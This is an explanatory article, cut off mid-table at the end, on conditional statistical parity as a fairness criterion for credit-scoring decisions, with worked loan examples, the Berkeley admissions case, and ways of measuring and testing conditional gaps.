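# Conditional statistical parity and legitimate features in credit scoring

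## Why can an overall gap in loan approvals mislead?

Conditional statistical parity is a fairness criterion for decisions such as whether to grant a loan. A lender meets it by approving members of two groups at the same rate when the applicants are alike in certain accepted respects, such as credit history or the amount requested. The criterion addresses a problem with the simpler check of comparing the groups' overall approval rates. That check can show a large gap when the lender treated nobody differently, and it can miss unequal treatment when the overall rates are the same.

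### From application to decision

A credit scoring model is a formula that uses a loan application to predict whether the applicant will repay the loan. Lenders have used such models for decades. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists common inputs, including credit history, loan purpose, loan amount, income, employment and housing status, as well as age, gender, marital status and address.

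To build the model, an analyst starts from past loans whose outcome the lender knows and looks for the pattern of features that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. In logistic regression, a standard method, every feature gets a weight. The model adds up a new applicant's weighted features and converts the total into a predicted probability of repayment between 0 and 1. Machine-learning models can capture more complex relationships among the features, but they can produce the same kind of number. As Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) point out in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, the records used to build any of these models show repayment or default only for people who received a loan, so they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

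The lender turns an applicant's repayment probability into a decision by setting a threshold. Suppose a loan earns the lender 100 euros if the borrower repays and costs it 900 euros if the borrower defaults. At a repayment probability of 0.9, the expected gain (0.9 × 100) and the expected loss (0.1 × 900) are both 90 euros, so a lender that wants only to avoid losing money on average approves everybody above 0.9 and turns down everybody below. Applicants at 0.89 and 0.91 therefore get different decisions, though their risk is nearly the same.

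A scholarship committee with a fixed number of awards ranks the candidates and goes down the list until the awards run out. *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, a 2011 paper by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders on training classifiers with biased records, argues that a threshold suits credit better, because loan applicants arrive one at a time and the lender can accept all who qualify. Under a threshold, approving one more woman does not require rejecting a man.

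### Protected attributes and the raw gap

Many countries forbid discrimination based on certain traits, such as sex, race and religion. These traits are called protected attributes, and auditors use them to divide applicants into the groups they compare.

Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs may not prevent discrimination, because other inputs can carry the same information. Žliobaitė and colleagues give the example of a postcode, which may correlate strongly with race, so a model without access to race can still produce racially discriminatory decisions by using the postcode. Deleting the postcode as well would remove information about local property values, which are relevant to the risk of a loan.

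So auditors look at the decisions as well as the inputs. The simplest condition on the decisions is statistical parity, or demographic parity, which for women and men reads:

P(approved | women) = P(approved | men)

The vertical bar means "among", so the condition requires the share of approvals among all women who applied to equal the share among all men who applied. Hurlin and colleagues describe it as the most commonly used definition of fairness. It does not include income, debts or repayment.

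The raw gap compares two groups' approval rates without adjusting for any other differences between them. It can be stated as a difference or as a ratio. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.75. The choice of measure affects how bad a gap looks. A difference of 4 points gives a ratio of 0.96 when the rates are 96% and 92%, but 0.5 when they are 8% and 4%. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 96% of men and 92% of women refuses women at twice the rate of men.

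A well-known rule of thumb for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's rate is suspect if it falls below 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The rule comes from hiring, not lending. Four United States agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal ban on discrimination at work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a lower rate as evidence of adverse impact, which leaves room for exceptions.

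The rule's standing in employment law has since become doubtful. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines.

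Hurlin and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule as an example of the ad hoc rules that people often use to decide whether two groups fare similarly enough. They would replace it with statistical tests. When there are few applicants, a single decision can change whether a lender passes the rule. If a lender approves 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.75, below the required 0.8, so the lender fails. Approving one more woman would have brought the ratio to 1.

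### A gap without unequal treatment

Conditional statistical parity addresses a problem that a larger sample does not fix. For example, a lender might have 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. It approves 20% of requests for large loans and 40% of requests for small ones, regardless of the applicant's sex. Most of the women ask for large loans, and most of the men ask for small ones.

| Requested amount | Women who applied | Women approved | Men who applied | Men approved | Approval rate, women | Approval rate, men |
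|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Small | 200 | 80 | 800 | 320 | 40% | 40% |
| All loans | 1,000 | 240 | 1,000 | 360 | 24% | 36% |

The numbers come from an example by Žliobaitė and colleagues about a fictitious university where most women apply to medicine and most men apply to computer science. Medicine is the harder programme to enter, and large loans take its place here.

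An auditor who saw only the bottom row would find a raw gap of 12 points and a ratio of 0.67, well under four-fifths, and would have some reason to suspect the lender of favouring men. The two rows above it remove that suspicion, because they show that women and men have the same chance of approval when they ask for large loans, and also when they ask for small ones.

The gap arises because an overall approval rate is an average weighted by the share of applicants who ask for each loan size, and those shares differ between the sexes. The overall rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% for women and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% for men. With only two loan sizes and equal treatment within each, the gap is the difference between the shares of men and women who ask for small loans (80% − 20% = 60 points) multiplied by the difference between the approval rates for small and large loans (40% − 20% =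 20 points), or 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

The gap arises only when women and men request different mix of loan sizes and the lender approves those sizes at different rates. If women and men had each split their requests evenly between the two sizes, both groups would have had a 30% approval rate. The same would have happened if the lender had approved 30% of requests for each size, whatever mix each group requested. The largest gap this lender could produce while treating women and men alike is 20 points, which would occur if every woman asked for a large loan and every man for a small one.

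Suppose a manager, alarmed by the 12-point gap, orders equal overall approval rates. The lender could achieve this by leaving men's rates unchanged and raising women's to 32% for large loans and 52% for small ones. Women's overall rate would then be 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 52% = 36%, the same as men's, so the lender would satisfy statistical parity. But for loans of either size, men's approval rate would now be 12 points lower than women's. An auditor who looked only at the overall rates would miss this gap.

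Žliobaitė and colleagues call this kind of result reverse discrimination. They objected that earlier methods for training fair classifiers tried to remove the entire gap, and so overcorrected whenever part of it had an acceptable explanation. One can dispute the label, since it assumes that the size of the requested loan is an acceptable explanation. Whether or not it is, overall approval rates can differ when the rates within each loan size are equal, and can be equal when those rates differ.

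In the example, we assume that the lender treated women and men alike. In real records, equal approval rates among people who asked for the same amount would be weaker evidence of equal treatment, because those women and men might still differ in income or credit history.

### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A relationship in the combined figures disappears or reverses within subgroups. In the loan example it disappears. Some writers use the name only for reversals, such as the slight one in the best-known historical case.

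In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap of nine percentage points and a ratio just under four-fifths. With so many applicants, chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The picture changes when one looks at the departments. In a textbook treatment, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest, which together took in over a third of all applicants:

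| Department | Women who applied | Men who applied | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Across these six departments the raw gap is 15 points, wider than on the campus as a whole. Yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six, and in the other two, C and E, they trailed by only 3 and 4 points. Men and women differed in where they applied. Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants, and slightly more than half of the men applied to one of these two, compared with 133 of the 1,835 women.

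To remove the effect of that choice, Freedman and colleagues recalculated the average admission rate for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The weighted rate is 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of this four-point gap comes from department A, where Berkeley admitted 82% of the women but only 108 had applied. The same calculation over the other five departments gives about 33% for both sexes. The figures for these six departments therefore give good reason to drop the claim that Berkeley favoured men, but much weaker reason to claim that it favoured women. For the campus as a whole, Žliobaitė and colleagues report that the original study of the admissions found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

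### What the split leaves open

Splitting the applicants by department or by loan size shows where a gap arises, but not why the groups applied as they did. In the loan example, the 800 women who asked for large loans may have had more expensive plans. They may have had less in savings than the men and so needed to borrow more for the same purchase. Or the lender's staff may have steered women towards larger loans. The table would be identical in all three cases, but few people would judge the lender the same way in each.

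The lender also needs a reason to be stricter about large loans. If the size of a loan had no bearing on whether people repaid it, the rule would put women at a disadvantage without protecting the lender. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore accept a feature as an explanation only if it gives objective information about the outcome. They see no objective truth about which feature is the more reasonable explanation, so they leave that choice to the law or to experts in the field. In their view, working hours may be a good reason for a difference in pay between women and men, but being a husband or a wife may not be, because it is so close in meaning to sex.

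The amount requested is harder to classify than either. To judge whether the 12-point gap is fair, we need to know why more women than men asked for large loans and decide whether that reason matters.

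## What exactly does conditional statistical parity require?

Before judging whether the requested amount can excuse a gap, one needs a precise statement of what it means to hold that amount equal. Let d = 1 stand for an approval and d = 0 for a refusal, and let G be the applicant's group. L is the conditioning set, the list of legitimate features that the comparison holds equal. A lender satisfies conditional statistical parity between groups a and b if

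P(d = 1 | L = l, G = a) = P(d = 1 | L = l, G = b) for every value l.

Capital L is the list of features, and small l is one set of values for them. If L contains only the requested amount, and amounts are either large or small, the formula stands for two equations. Women and men who ask for large loans must have the same approval rate, and so must women and men who ask for small ones. If L also contains a credit history with three grades, there are six equations. Applicants who share values for all the features form a stratum, so the criterion requires statistical parity within each stratum. If a stratum contains only women or only men, the formula imposes no condition on it because there is nothing to compare.

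The mathematics doesn't restrict what goes into L. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the same equation and allows L to be any feature or combination of features other than the decision and the protected attribute.

The criterion also extends to more than two groups and more than two possible decisions. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a bank that offers a micro-loan, a standard credit or a premium line to applicants from three groups. Within each income stratum, all three groups must receive each product at the same rate. A bank that lent to everybody would still fail if it gave one group mostly micro-loans.

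### Where the criterion comes from

Žliobaitė and colleagues worked out the idea in 2011 under the name "conditional non-discrimination" and called the feature held equal an explanatory attribute. They wanted to remove only the part of a gap that this attribute could not explain, so they needed a way to calculate that part. The same three researchers published a longer journal article on the subject, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, in 2013.

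The present name and form come from work on criminal courts. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied algorithms that help judges decide which defendants to detain before trial. Under their version of the criterion, black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions, for example, are detained at equal rates. They write it as

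E[d(X) | ℓ(X), g(X)] = E[d(X) | ℓ(X)].

X is everything the decision maker can observe about a person, and d(X) is the probability of detention. The function g gives the person's group, and ℓ keeps only the factors considered legitimate. The equation means that among people with the same legitimate factors, the expected detention rate does not depend on group. For two groups that both appear in every stratum, this is equivalent to the condition above.

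*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) calls conditional statistical parity "conditional demographic parity", which it traces to the 2011 and 2013 papers. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) credits a broader term, "conditional parity", to a 2017 paper by Ritov, Sun and Zhao.

### Splitting the raw gap

The 2011 paper divides the raw gap into an explained part and a remainder. The derivation starts from the weighted average in the previous section, now written for any number of strata:

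P(d = 1 | men) = Σ P(l | men) × P(d = 1 | l, men).

Σ means the sum of the products over all strata. The same formula holds for women, and the raw gap, D_all, is the men's rate minus the women's. This gap can arise because men and women fall into different strata or because the lender treats them differently within a stratum.

To isolate the effect of falling into different strata, imagine that the lender had used a single approval rate, r(l), for everybody in stratum l. The gap would then have been

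D_expl = Σ [P(l | men) − P(l | women)] × r(l).

This is the explained part. Žliobaitė and colleagues call the rest "bad discrimination", so that D_all = D_expl + D_bad. Subtracting D_expl from D_all gives

D_bad = Σ P(l | men) × [P(d = 1 | l, men) − r(l)] + Σ P(l | women) × [r(l) − P(d = 1 | l, women)].

The first sum measures how far men's approval rates lie above the reference rate, and the second how far women's lie below it. Žliobaitė and colleagues set r(l) to the midpoint between the men's and women's rates in the stratum. D_bad then becomes a weighted average of the conditional gaps, where each stratum's weight is the average of the share of all men and the share of all women who fall in it.

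This version of the loan example from the previous section has a biased lender. The applicants are the same, but at each loan size the women's approval rate is 5 percentage points lower than before and the men's is 5 points higher.

| Requested amount | Women who applied | Women approved | Men who applied | Men approved | Approval rate, women | Approval rate, men | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
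| Large | 800 | 120 | 200 | 50 | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Small | 200 | 70 | 800 | 360 | 35% | 45% | 40% |
| All loans | 1,000 | 190 | 1,000 | 410 | 19% | 41% | |

The raw gap is 41% − 19% = 22 points. If the lender had used the midpoint rates for everyone, it would have approved 24% of women and 36% of men, so the requested amount explains 12 points. The other 10 points are the conditional gap, which here is the same for large and small loans.

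The explained part can also be negative. Suppose instead that 80% of the women ask for small loans and 80% of the men ask for large ones, while the four approval rates stay the same. The lender now approves 31% of women and 29% of men. Women appear to have a slight advantage, but their approval rate is still 10 points lower than men's at each loan size. The explained part is −12 points and the remainder is still 10.

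Žliobaitė later calls the remainder the "unexplained difference" in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015). That name is safer than "bad discrimination" when working with real records, because the remainder also includes any relevant difference that L leaves out.

### The choice of reference rate

The size of the explained part depends on the reference rate. One alternative to the midpoint is the pooled rate, the share of all applicants in a stratum whom the lender approved. The lender approved 170 of 1,000 requests for large loans (17%) and 430 of 1,000 requests for small ones (43%). (The 2011 paper's text has 44%, but the counts in its table give 43%.) With these rates, the explained part is 0.6 × (43% − 17%) = 15.6 points, which leaves 6.4 points as measured bias. That is more than a third less than the midpoint gives, though the lender's decisions are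 the same.

Žliobaitė and colleagues justify the midpoint with a model of how biased decisions arise. The decision maker scores each applicant fairly, then adds a fixed bonus to men's scores, subtracts the same amount from women's, and approves everyone above a threshold. One of the scenarios they simulated with this model reproduces the rates in the table. In loan terms, scores are spread evenly from 1 to 100, and a fair lender would require more than 80 for a large loan and more than 60 for a small one, so it would approve 20% of requests for large loans and 40% for small ones.

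If the lender now adds 5 points to every man's score and subtracts 5 from every woman's, a man needs a fair score above 75 for a large loan and a woman needs one above 85. Their approval rates are then 25% and 15%. For small loans, the cut-offs are 55 for men and 65 for women, and the approval rates are 45% and 35%. The midpoint between the men's and women's rates is still the fair lender's rate, 20% for large loans and 40% for small ones. But the pooled rate for large loans falls to 17% because women make 80% of those requests, and the pooled rate for small loans rises to 43% because men make 80% of those.

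Using the midpoint raises the number of approvals for large loans from 170 to 200 and lowers the number for small loans from 430 to 400. A lender that uses a threshold can accommodate this change, but a committee with a fixed number of awards might have more reason to keep the pooled rates.

The argument for the midpoint makes the strong assumptions that women and men in the same stratum are equally creditworthy and that the bonus for men is as large as the penalty for women. If the lender judged men correctly but marked women down, the men's rates would be the right reference. The choice of reference makes no difference in the example, because the rates for small loans are 20 points above those for large loans whether one uses the men's rates, the women's or the midpoints.

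The choice of reference rates can make a large difference in other cases. Suppose the lender approves 20% of both sexes for large loans, but 50% of men and 30% of women for small ones. The raw gap is again 22 points. The requested amount explains 18 of those points if the men's rates are the reference, 6 if the women's are, and 12 if the midpoint is. It is impossible to tell from the records which reference is right, because they do not show what an unbiased lender would have done.

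This choice does not affect whether the lender meets conditional statistical parity. If women and men have the same approval rate in every stratum, all these reference rates coincide and the remainder is zero. But the remainder can also be zero when the lender violates the criterion. A lender might approve 15% of women and 25% of men for large loans, and 45% of women and 35% of men for small ones. With the midpoint as the reference, women's disadvantage on large loans cancels their advantage on small ones, so D_bad is zero even though approval rates differ at both loan sizes.

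### How a lender can pass and still carry over an old bias

Žliobaitė and colleagues want a corrected model to give women and men equal rates within each stratum, and they want those rates to match the reference rates. The 2017 definition requires only equal rates, which makes it easier to check but also easier to satisfy.

Suppose a lender was biased against women, approving 35% of men and 25% of women for both large and small loans. Most women ask for large loans and most men for small ones, so the records show approvals for 27% of large requests and 33% of small ones. An analyst deletes the applicants' sex and trains a new model on these records. If the model reproduces the two rates, women and men who ask for the same amount have the same chance of approval, and the lender satisfies conditional statistical parity. It still approves 28.2% of women and 31.8% of men. This 3.6-point gap comes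 entirely from the old bias, which now takes the form of a lower approval rate for large loans.

Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated 10,000 women and 10,000 men applying to a fictitious university. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, on biased admissions decisions without including the applicants' gender. The tree still picked up the bias through the choice of programme, and the effect was stronger when that choice was more closely related to gender.

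They call the effect redlining, after banks that refused loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. Žliobaitė uses these banks to explain why her 2015 definition of fairness has two parts. People who differ only in a protected attribute should receive the same prediction, and differences between groups should be no larger than their other characteristics justify. The banks treated neighbours of different races the same, so comparing neighbours would not have revealed the discrimination. The harm came from how harshly the banks treated neighbourhoods where few white people lived. Žliobaitė admits that working out how large a difference is justified is "non-trivial and very challenging".

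Conditional statistical parity does not specify how a lender should use a legitimate feature. If the requested loan amount is in L, the set of legitimate features, a lender can approve 90% of small loans and 1% of large ones and still satisfy the criterion, as long as it approves women and men at the same rate for each loan size. Accepting a feature as legitimate therefore means accepting every use the lender makes of it, including uses unrelated to risk.

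### What changes as the conditioning set grows

Adding a feature to L permits the lender to treat applicants differently based on that feature. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, illustrate this with a woman at a consulting firm who complains that the firm treats men in her position better. By comparing herself only with those men, she accepts that the firm may treat people in other positions differently.

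Conditional parity generalises conditional statistical parity. It requires some result, such as a decision, a score or an interest rate, to have the same distribution in every group once certain attributes are fixed. Several well-known fairness criteria are special cases that differ in what they hold fixed.

| Held equal | Resulting condition on loan approvals |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Statistical parity |
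| Accepted features, such as the requested amount | Conditional statistical parity |
| Every input of the model | Met by any model that does not use the protected attribute |
| Whether the applicant would repay | Equalised odds |

If L is empty, all applicants belong to a single stratum, and the criterion is statistical parity. Adding features to L can reveal a gap as well as explain one, so the gap does not always shrink as features are added. In the previous section, for example, the manager equalised the overall rates and thereby opened a 12-point gap at each loan size.

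If L contains every input to the model and excludes the protected attribute, the lender passes automatically, because two applicants with the same inputs get the same output whatever their sex. Ritov and colleagues point out that the criterion becomes vacuous when L includes proxies, and give car insurance as an example. Insurers in the United States have long charged drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods more, citing a higher risk of accidents, while consumer advocates suspect that this is a way around the ban on discriminatory rates. If the postcode is in L, the auditor compares only drivers with the same postcode and can't see the difference between neighbourhoods.

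A long list of features also leaves few applicants who match on all of them. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that if every applicant is unique, an auditor will observe no discrimination, because there is nobody to compare each applicant with.

Equalised odds holds a different kind of thing equal, namely the true outcome. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would repay and Y = 0 that the applicant would default. The criterion requires two equalities:

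P(d = 1 | Y = 1, women) = P(d = 1 | Y = 1, men)

P(d = 1 | Y = 0, women) = P(d = 1 | Y = 0, men)

Equalized odds requires that women who would repay have the same chance of a loan as men who would repay, and likewise for those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the first equality. The formula for equalized odds has the same form as the one for conditional statistical parity, but it conditions on whether the applicant would repay (Y), which is not on the application form and is unknown to the lender when it decides.

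A lender can satisfy conditional statistical parity while selecting carelessly within a group, because the criterion does not refer to repayment. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, group it with statistical parity and warn that such criteria let a decision maker choose carefully in one group and at random in another. A lender could study the finances of every man who asks for a small loan and approve the best 40%, then approve 40% of the women at random. This would satisfy conditional statistical parity with the requested amount as L, but it would fail equalised odds, because a man who would repay would be more likely to get a loan than a woman who would repay.

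### Why parity within strata and parity overall usually conflict

When a lender meets conditional statistical parity, r(l) is simply the approval rate that both groups share in stratum l, and D_bad is zero. The raw gap is then equal to the explained part:

D_all = Σ [P(l | men) − P(l | women)] × r(l).

With two strata, such as large and small loans, this sum is the product from the previous section. It is not zero if men and women request large loans in different proportions and the lender approves the two sizes at different rates. In that case, a lender with parity at each loan size cannot also have parity overall.

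With three or more strata, the terms can cancel. Suppose a lender approves 20% of large loans, 30% of medium loans and 40% of small loans for both sexes. Among women, 40% apply for large loans, 20% for medium and 40% for small. Among men, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 30%, so the lender satisfies both statistical parity and conditional statistical parity even though women and men ask for different amounts. In real records, the terms would cancel exactly only by coincidence.

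Equalised odds has only two strata, the people who would repay and the people who would not, so it conflicts strictly with statistical parity. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that both can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate or the classifier is no better than random. Their example is an imaginary bank that uses a model to preselect mortgage applications. Of 2,000 younger applicants, 200 would repay on time (10%), and of 6,000 more experienced ones, 2,000 would (33%). In one of their scenarios, the model selects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both age groups, which satisfies both criteria but is no better than selecting applicants at random.

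If the model improves and selects 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, again in both groups, it still satisfies equalised odds. But it selects 26% of the younger applicants (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%) and 40% of the experienced ones, a raw gap of 14 points. The better the model separates people who repay from those who don't, the wider this gap becomes.

### Calibration, blindness and matched individuals

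A repayment score is calibrated across groups if women and men with the same score go on to repay equally often. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe calibration as the dominant fairness criterion for risk scores. A lender can have calibrated scores and still fail conditional statistical parity. Suppose its scores are accurate for both sexes and it approves everyone who scores above 0.9. If the women who ask for small loans have lower incomes than the men who do, a smaller share of them may score above 0.9, and their approval rate will then be lower than that of men who ask for the same amount.

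Conditional statistical parity can miss bias in a credit score when the legitimate feature L is the score itself. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* gives an example that requires equal approval rates for men and women with identical credit scores. Every lender that applies a single threshold to the score passes this test, even if the score underrates women (for example, if women who score 0.85 repay as often as men who score 0.9).

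Conditional statistical parity restricts a model's decisions, whereas blindness, the removal of the protected attribute from the inputs, restricts what the model may use. A blind model is guaranteed to satisfy conditional statistical parity only when L covers all its inputs. If L contains only the requested amount and the model also uses the postcode, women and men who ask for the same amount can still have unequal approval rates. To close this gap, a lender may have to take sex into account, for instance by setting different thresholds for women and men, which blindness forbids.

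Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard conditional statistical parity as a way to keep the intuitive appeal of blindness while reducing its weaknesses. This holds only if L, the set of legitimate factors, is small. Their definition refers to a "limited set", and each input an auditor adds brings the criterion closer to blindness.

Conditional statistical parity also does not guarantee that two similar people receive the same decision. If a lender approves 40% of women and 40% of men who ask for small loans, it may still refuse a woman and approve a man whose applications are otherwise identical, as long as other decisions keep the rates equal. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, addresses such cases by requiring that similar people be treated similarly. To apply it, someone has to define a measure of how similar any two applicants are, while conditional statistical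 parity requires only a list of legitimate features.

Courts sometimes make another comparison. Ritov and colleagues quote a 1996 ruling on employment discrimination, in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. For a loan, the equivalent question is whether the lender would have approved a particular woman had she been a man. Her income and work history might then have been different too, so the answer depends on assumptions about how her sex affected them. Conditional statistical parity avoids these assumptions by comparing women with men who actually applied, but it requires enough applicants of both sexes in each stratum.

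## How is it measured on loan data?

An auditor starts with a table of applications. Each row records the lender's decision, the applicant's group and the features in L. The auditor sorts the rows into strata by those features and computes the conditional gap in each stratum, here the men's approval rate minus the women's. To reach a verdict, the auditor must still combine the gaps, allow for chance and decide how large a gap to accept.

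### Averaging the strata

Suppose 200 men and 100 women ask a lender for large loans, and 1,800 men and 100 women ask for small ones. The women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than the men's for large loans and the same as the men's for small ones. The average gap depends on how much weight each loan size gets.

| Weight of a stratum | Weight on large loans | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
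| The same for every stratum | 50% | 10 points |
| Its share of all applicants | 14% | 2.7 points |
| The average of its share of the men and its share of the women | 30% | 6 points |
| The weight implied by a regression | 41% | 8.3 points |

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* describes the first three options. Weighting by the number of applicants gives the smallest gap because most applicants are men who want small loans, even though half of the women faced the 20-point gap. Averaging the two groups' shares keeps the larger group from dominating and gives the same weights as the midpoint method in the previous section.

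The last row comes from regression, the usual method in economics. The analyst fits the equation

approved = c(l) + b × woman,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and c(l) is a separate constant for each stratum. The coefficient b estimates how far women's approval rate lies above or below men's when the legitimate features are equal. A stratum with m men and w women gets a weight proportional to m × w / (m + w), so strata with few members of either group count for little.

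*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness* gives a toy example in which a lender approves 50% of men and 50% of women overall, but the women's approval rate is 20 points lower at each of three income levels. The women's higher incomes offset this gap in the overall rates, so a regression on sex alone would show no difference. With a constant for each income level, the coefficient for women, b, is −0.20.

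Hurlin and colleagues report that most studies of discrimination in lending use regressions of this kind. A statistically significant coefficient on the protected attribute counts as a sign of discrimination if it is negative when the outcome is approval, or positive when the outcome is the interest rate.

A regression can also include the requested amount as a number, without dividing it into bands. The analyst must then assume a shape for the relationship between amount and approval, such as a straight line. If the approval rate drops suddenly at some amount, the line misses the drop, and b can absorb part of the error.

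### Conditional demographic disparity

Another measure compares the make-up of the refused applicants with that of the approved ones. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, proposed it as standard statistical evidence for European discrimination cases, under the name conditional demographic disparity. Within a stratum, the disparity for women is

DD(l) = women's share of refusals − women's share of approvals.

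A positive value means that women make up more of the refused than of the approved. To get a single figure, AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, weights each stratum by its number of applicants:

CDD = Σ [n(l) / n] × DD(l).

Here n(l) is the number of applicants in the stratum and n the number in the whole table. The biased lender from the previous section, whose approval rate for women was 10 points lower at each loan size, gives these figures:

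| Requested amount | Women refused | Men refused | Women's share of refusals | Women approved | Men approved | Women's share of approvals | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 680 | 150 | 81.9% | 120 | 50 | 70.6% | 0.113 |
| Small | 130 | 440 | 22.8% | 70 | 360 | 16.3% | 0.065 |
| All loans | 810 | 590 | 57.9% | 190 | 410 | 31.7% | 0.262 |

Each loan size has 1,000 applicants, so CDD is the simple average of 0.113 and 0.065, or 0.089. Without conditioning, the disparity is 0.262.

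The gap in approval rates is 10 points at both loan sizes, yet the disparity for large loans is nearly twice that for small ones. A little algebra shows why. If p is the women's share of the applicants in a stratum and r the stratum's overall approval rate, then

DD = (men's rate − women's rate) × p(1 − p) / [r(1 − r)].

The same gap in rates therefore produces a larger disparity when the lender approves almost everybody or almost nobody, and a smaller one when one group is rare. In an extreme case from the Berkeley admissions figures, the disparity is −0.09 in department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's, but still −0.05 in department F, where the rates were 7% and 6%. The counts that Wachter and colleagues print give a CDD of −0.02 over all six departments, compared with 0.14 before conditioning.

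As with the midpoint method, opposite gaps can cancel in the average. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each loan size. The lender approves 60 men and 40 women for large loans, and 40 men and 60 women for small loans. Women make up 60% of the refusals and 40% of the approvals for large loans, so DD is 0.2. For small loans it is −0.2, so CDD is zero even though the lender violates conditional statistical parity at both loan sizes. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)*, which applies the formula to a model's decisions, describes values near zero as showing no disparity "on average". An auditor should report DD for each stratum alongside CDD.

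### Testing for chance

Even a lender that treats both groups alike will show some gap between them in a finite set of applications. Hurlin and colleagues (*Management Science*, January 2026) therefore test conditional statistical parity as a hypothesis. It holds if the model's decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute among applicants in the same "homogeneous risk class", a group of borrowers with similar creditworthiness.

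Hurlin and colleagues offer two ways to form the classes. The analyst can choose features known to matter most for creditworthiness, or use a clustering algorithm to group similar applicants. Clustering saves the analyst from choosing the important features in advance, but it doesn't address which features are legitimate. Their examples of features to match on include marital status, although the United States Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on that basis.

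Their test compares the number of approvals and refusals for each group with the numbers one would expect if group made no difference. The biased lender approved 17% of all requests for large loans, so one would expect 136 approvals among the 800 women who made such requests. The actual number was 120. For every such cell, the analyst computes

(observed − expected)² / expected

and adds up the results over all cells and classes. If the lender meets the criterion and the sample is large, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are classes.

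Large loans contribute 11.3 to the total and small loans 6.5, which sum to 17.9 before rounding. With two classes, the total for a lender that meets the criterion would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects parity. If the lender had one-tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, the total would be 1.8 and the test would not reject parity. A biased lender can therefore pass if it has too few applicants for the test to detect the bias.

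The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which Hurlin and colleagues mention as an alternative, adds up the differences between observed and expected approvals across strata before squaring the total. It is therefore good at detecting a small bias that runs in the same direction in many strata, but it misses biases that cancel out across strata. In the example where CDD was zero, women received 10 fewer approvals than expected for large loans and 10 more for small ones, so this statistic is also zero. The statistic that squares each stratum's difference before adding is 16, far above 6.0.

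Hurlin and colleagues applied their test to 1,000 German consumer loans, where most of their models passed once they had removed sex from the inputs. They used a clustering algorithm to form only two classes of applicants and tested the models on the same loans they had used to build them, to keep enough observations. A model can fit its own training data unusually well, which may distort the test, and applicants within such broad classes may still differ a great deal. Their second data set, with 25,983 credit card clients in Taiwan, was large enough for them to set aside a third of the records for testing.

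### Where to cut a continuous feature

Broad classes can cause problems, as with the requested amount. Few applicants ask for the same sum, so an auditor usually groups amounts into bands. Suppose a lender approves 80% of requests up to 2,500 euros and 60% of larger requests up to 5,000 euros, whoever makes them. Among the applicants, 300 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women request an amount in the lower band.

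| Requested amount | Men who applied | Men approved | Women who applied | Women approved | Approval rate, men | Approval rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
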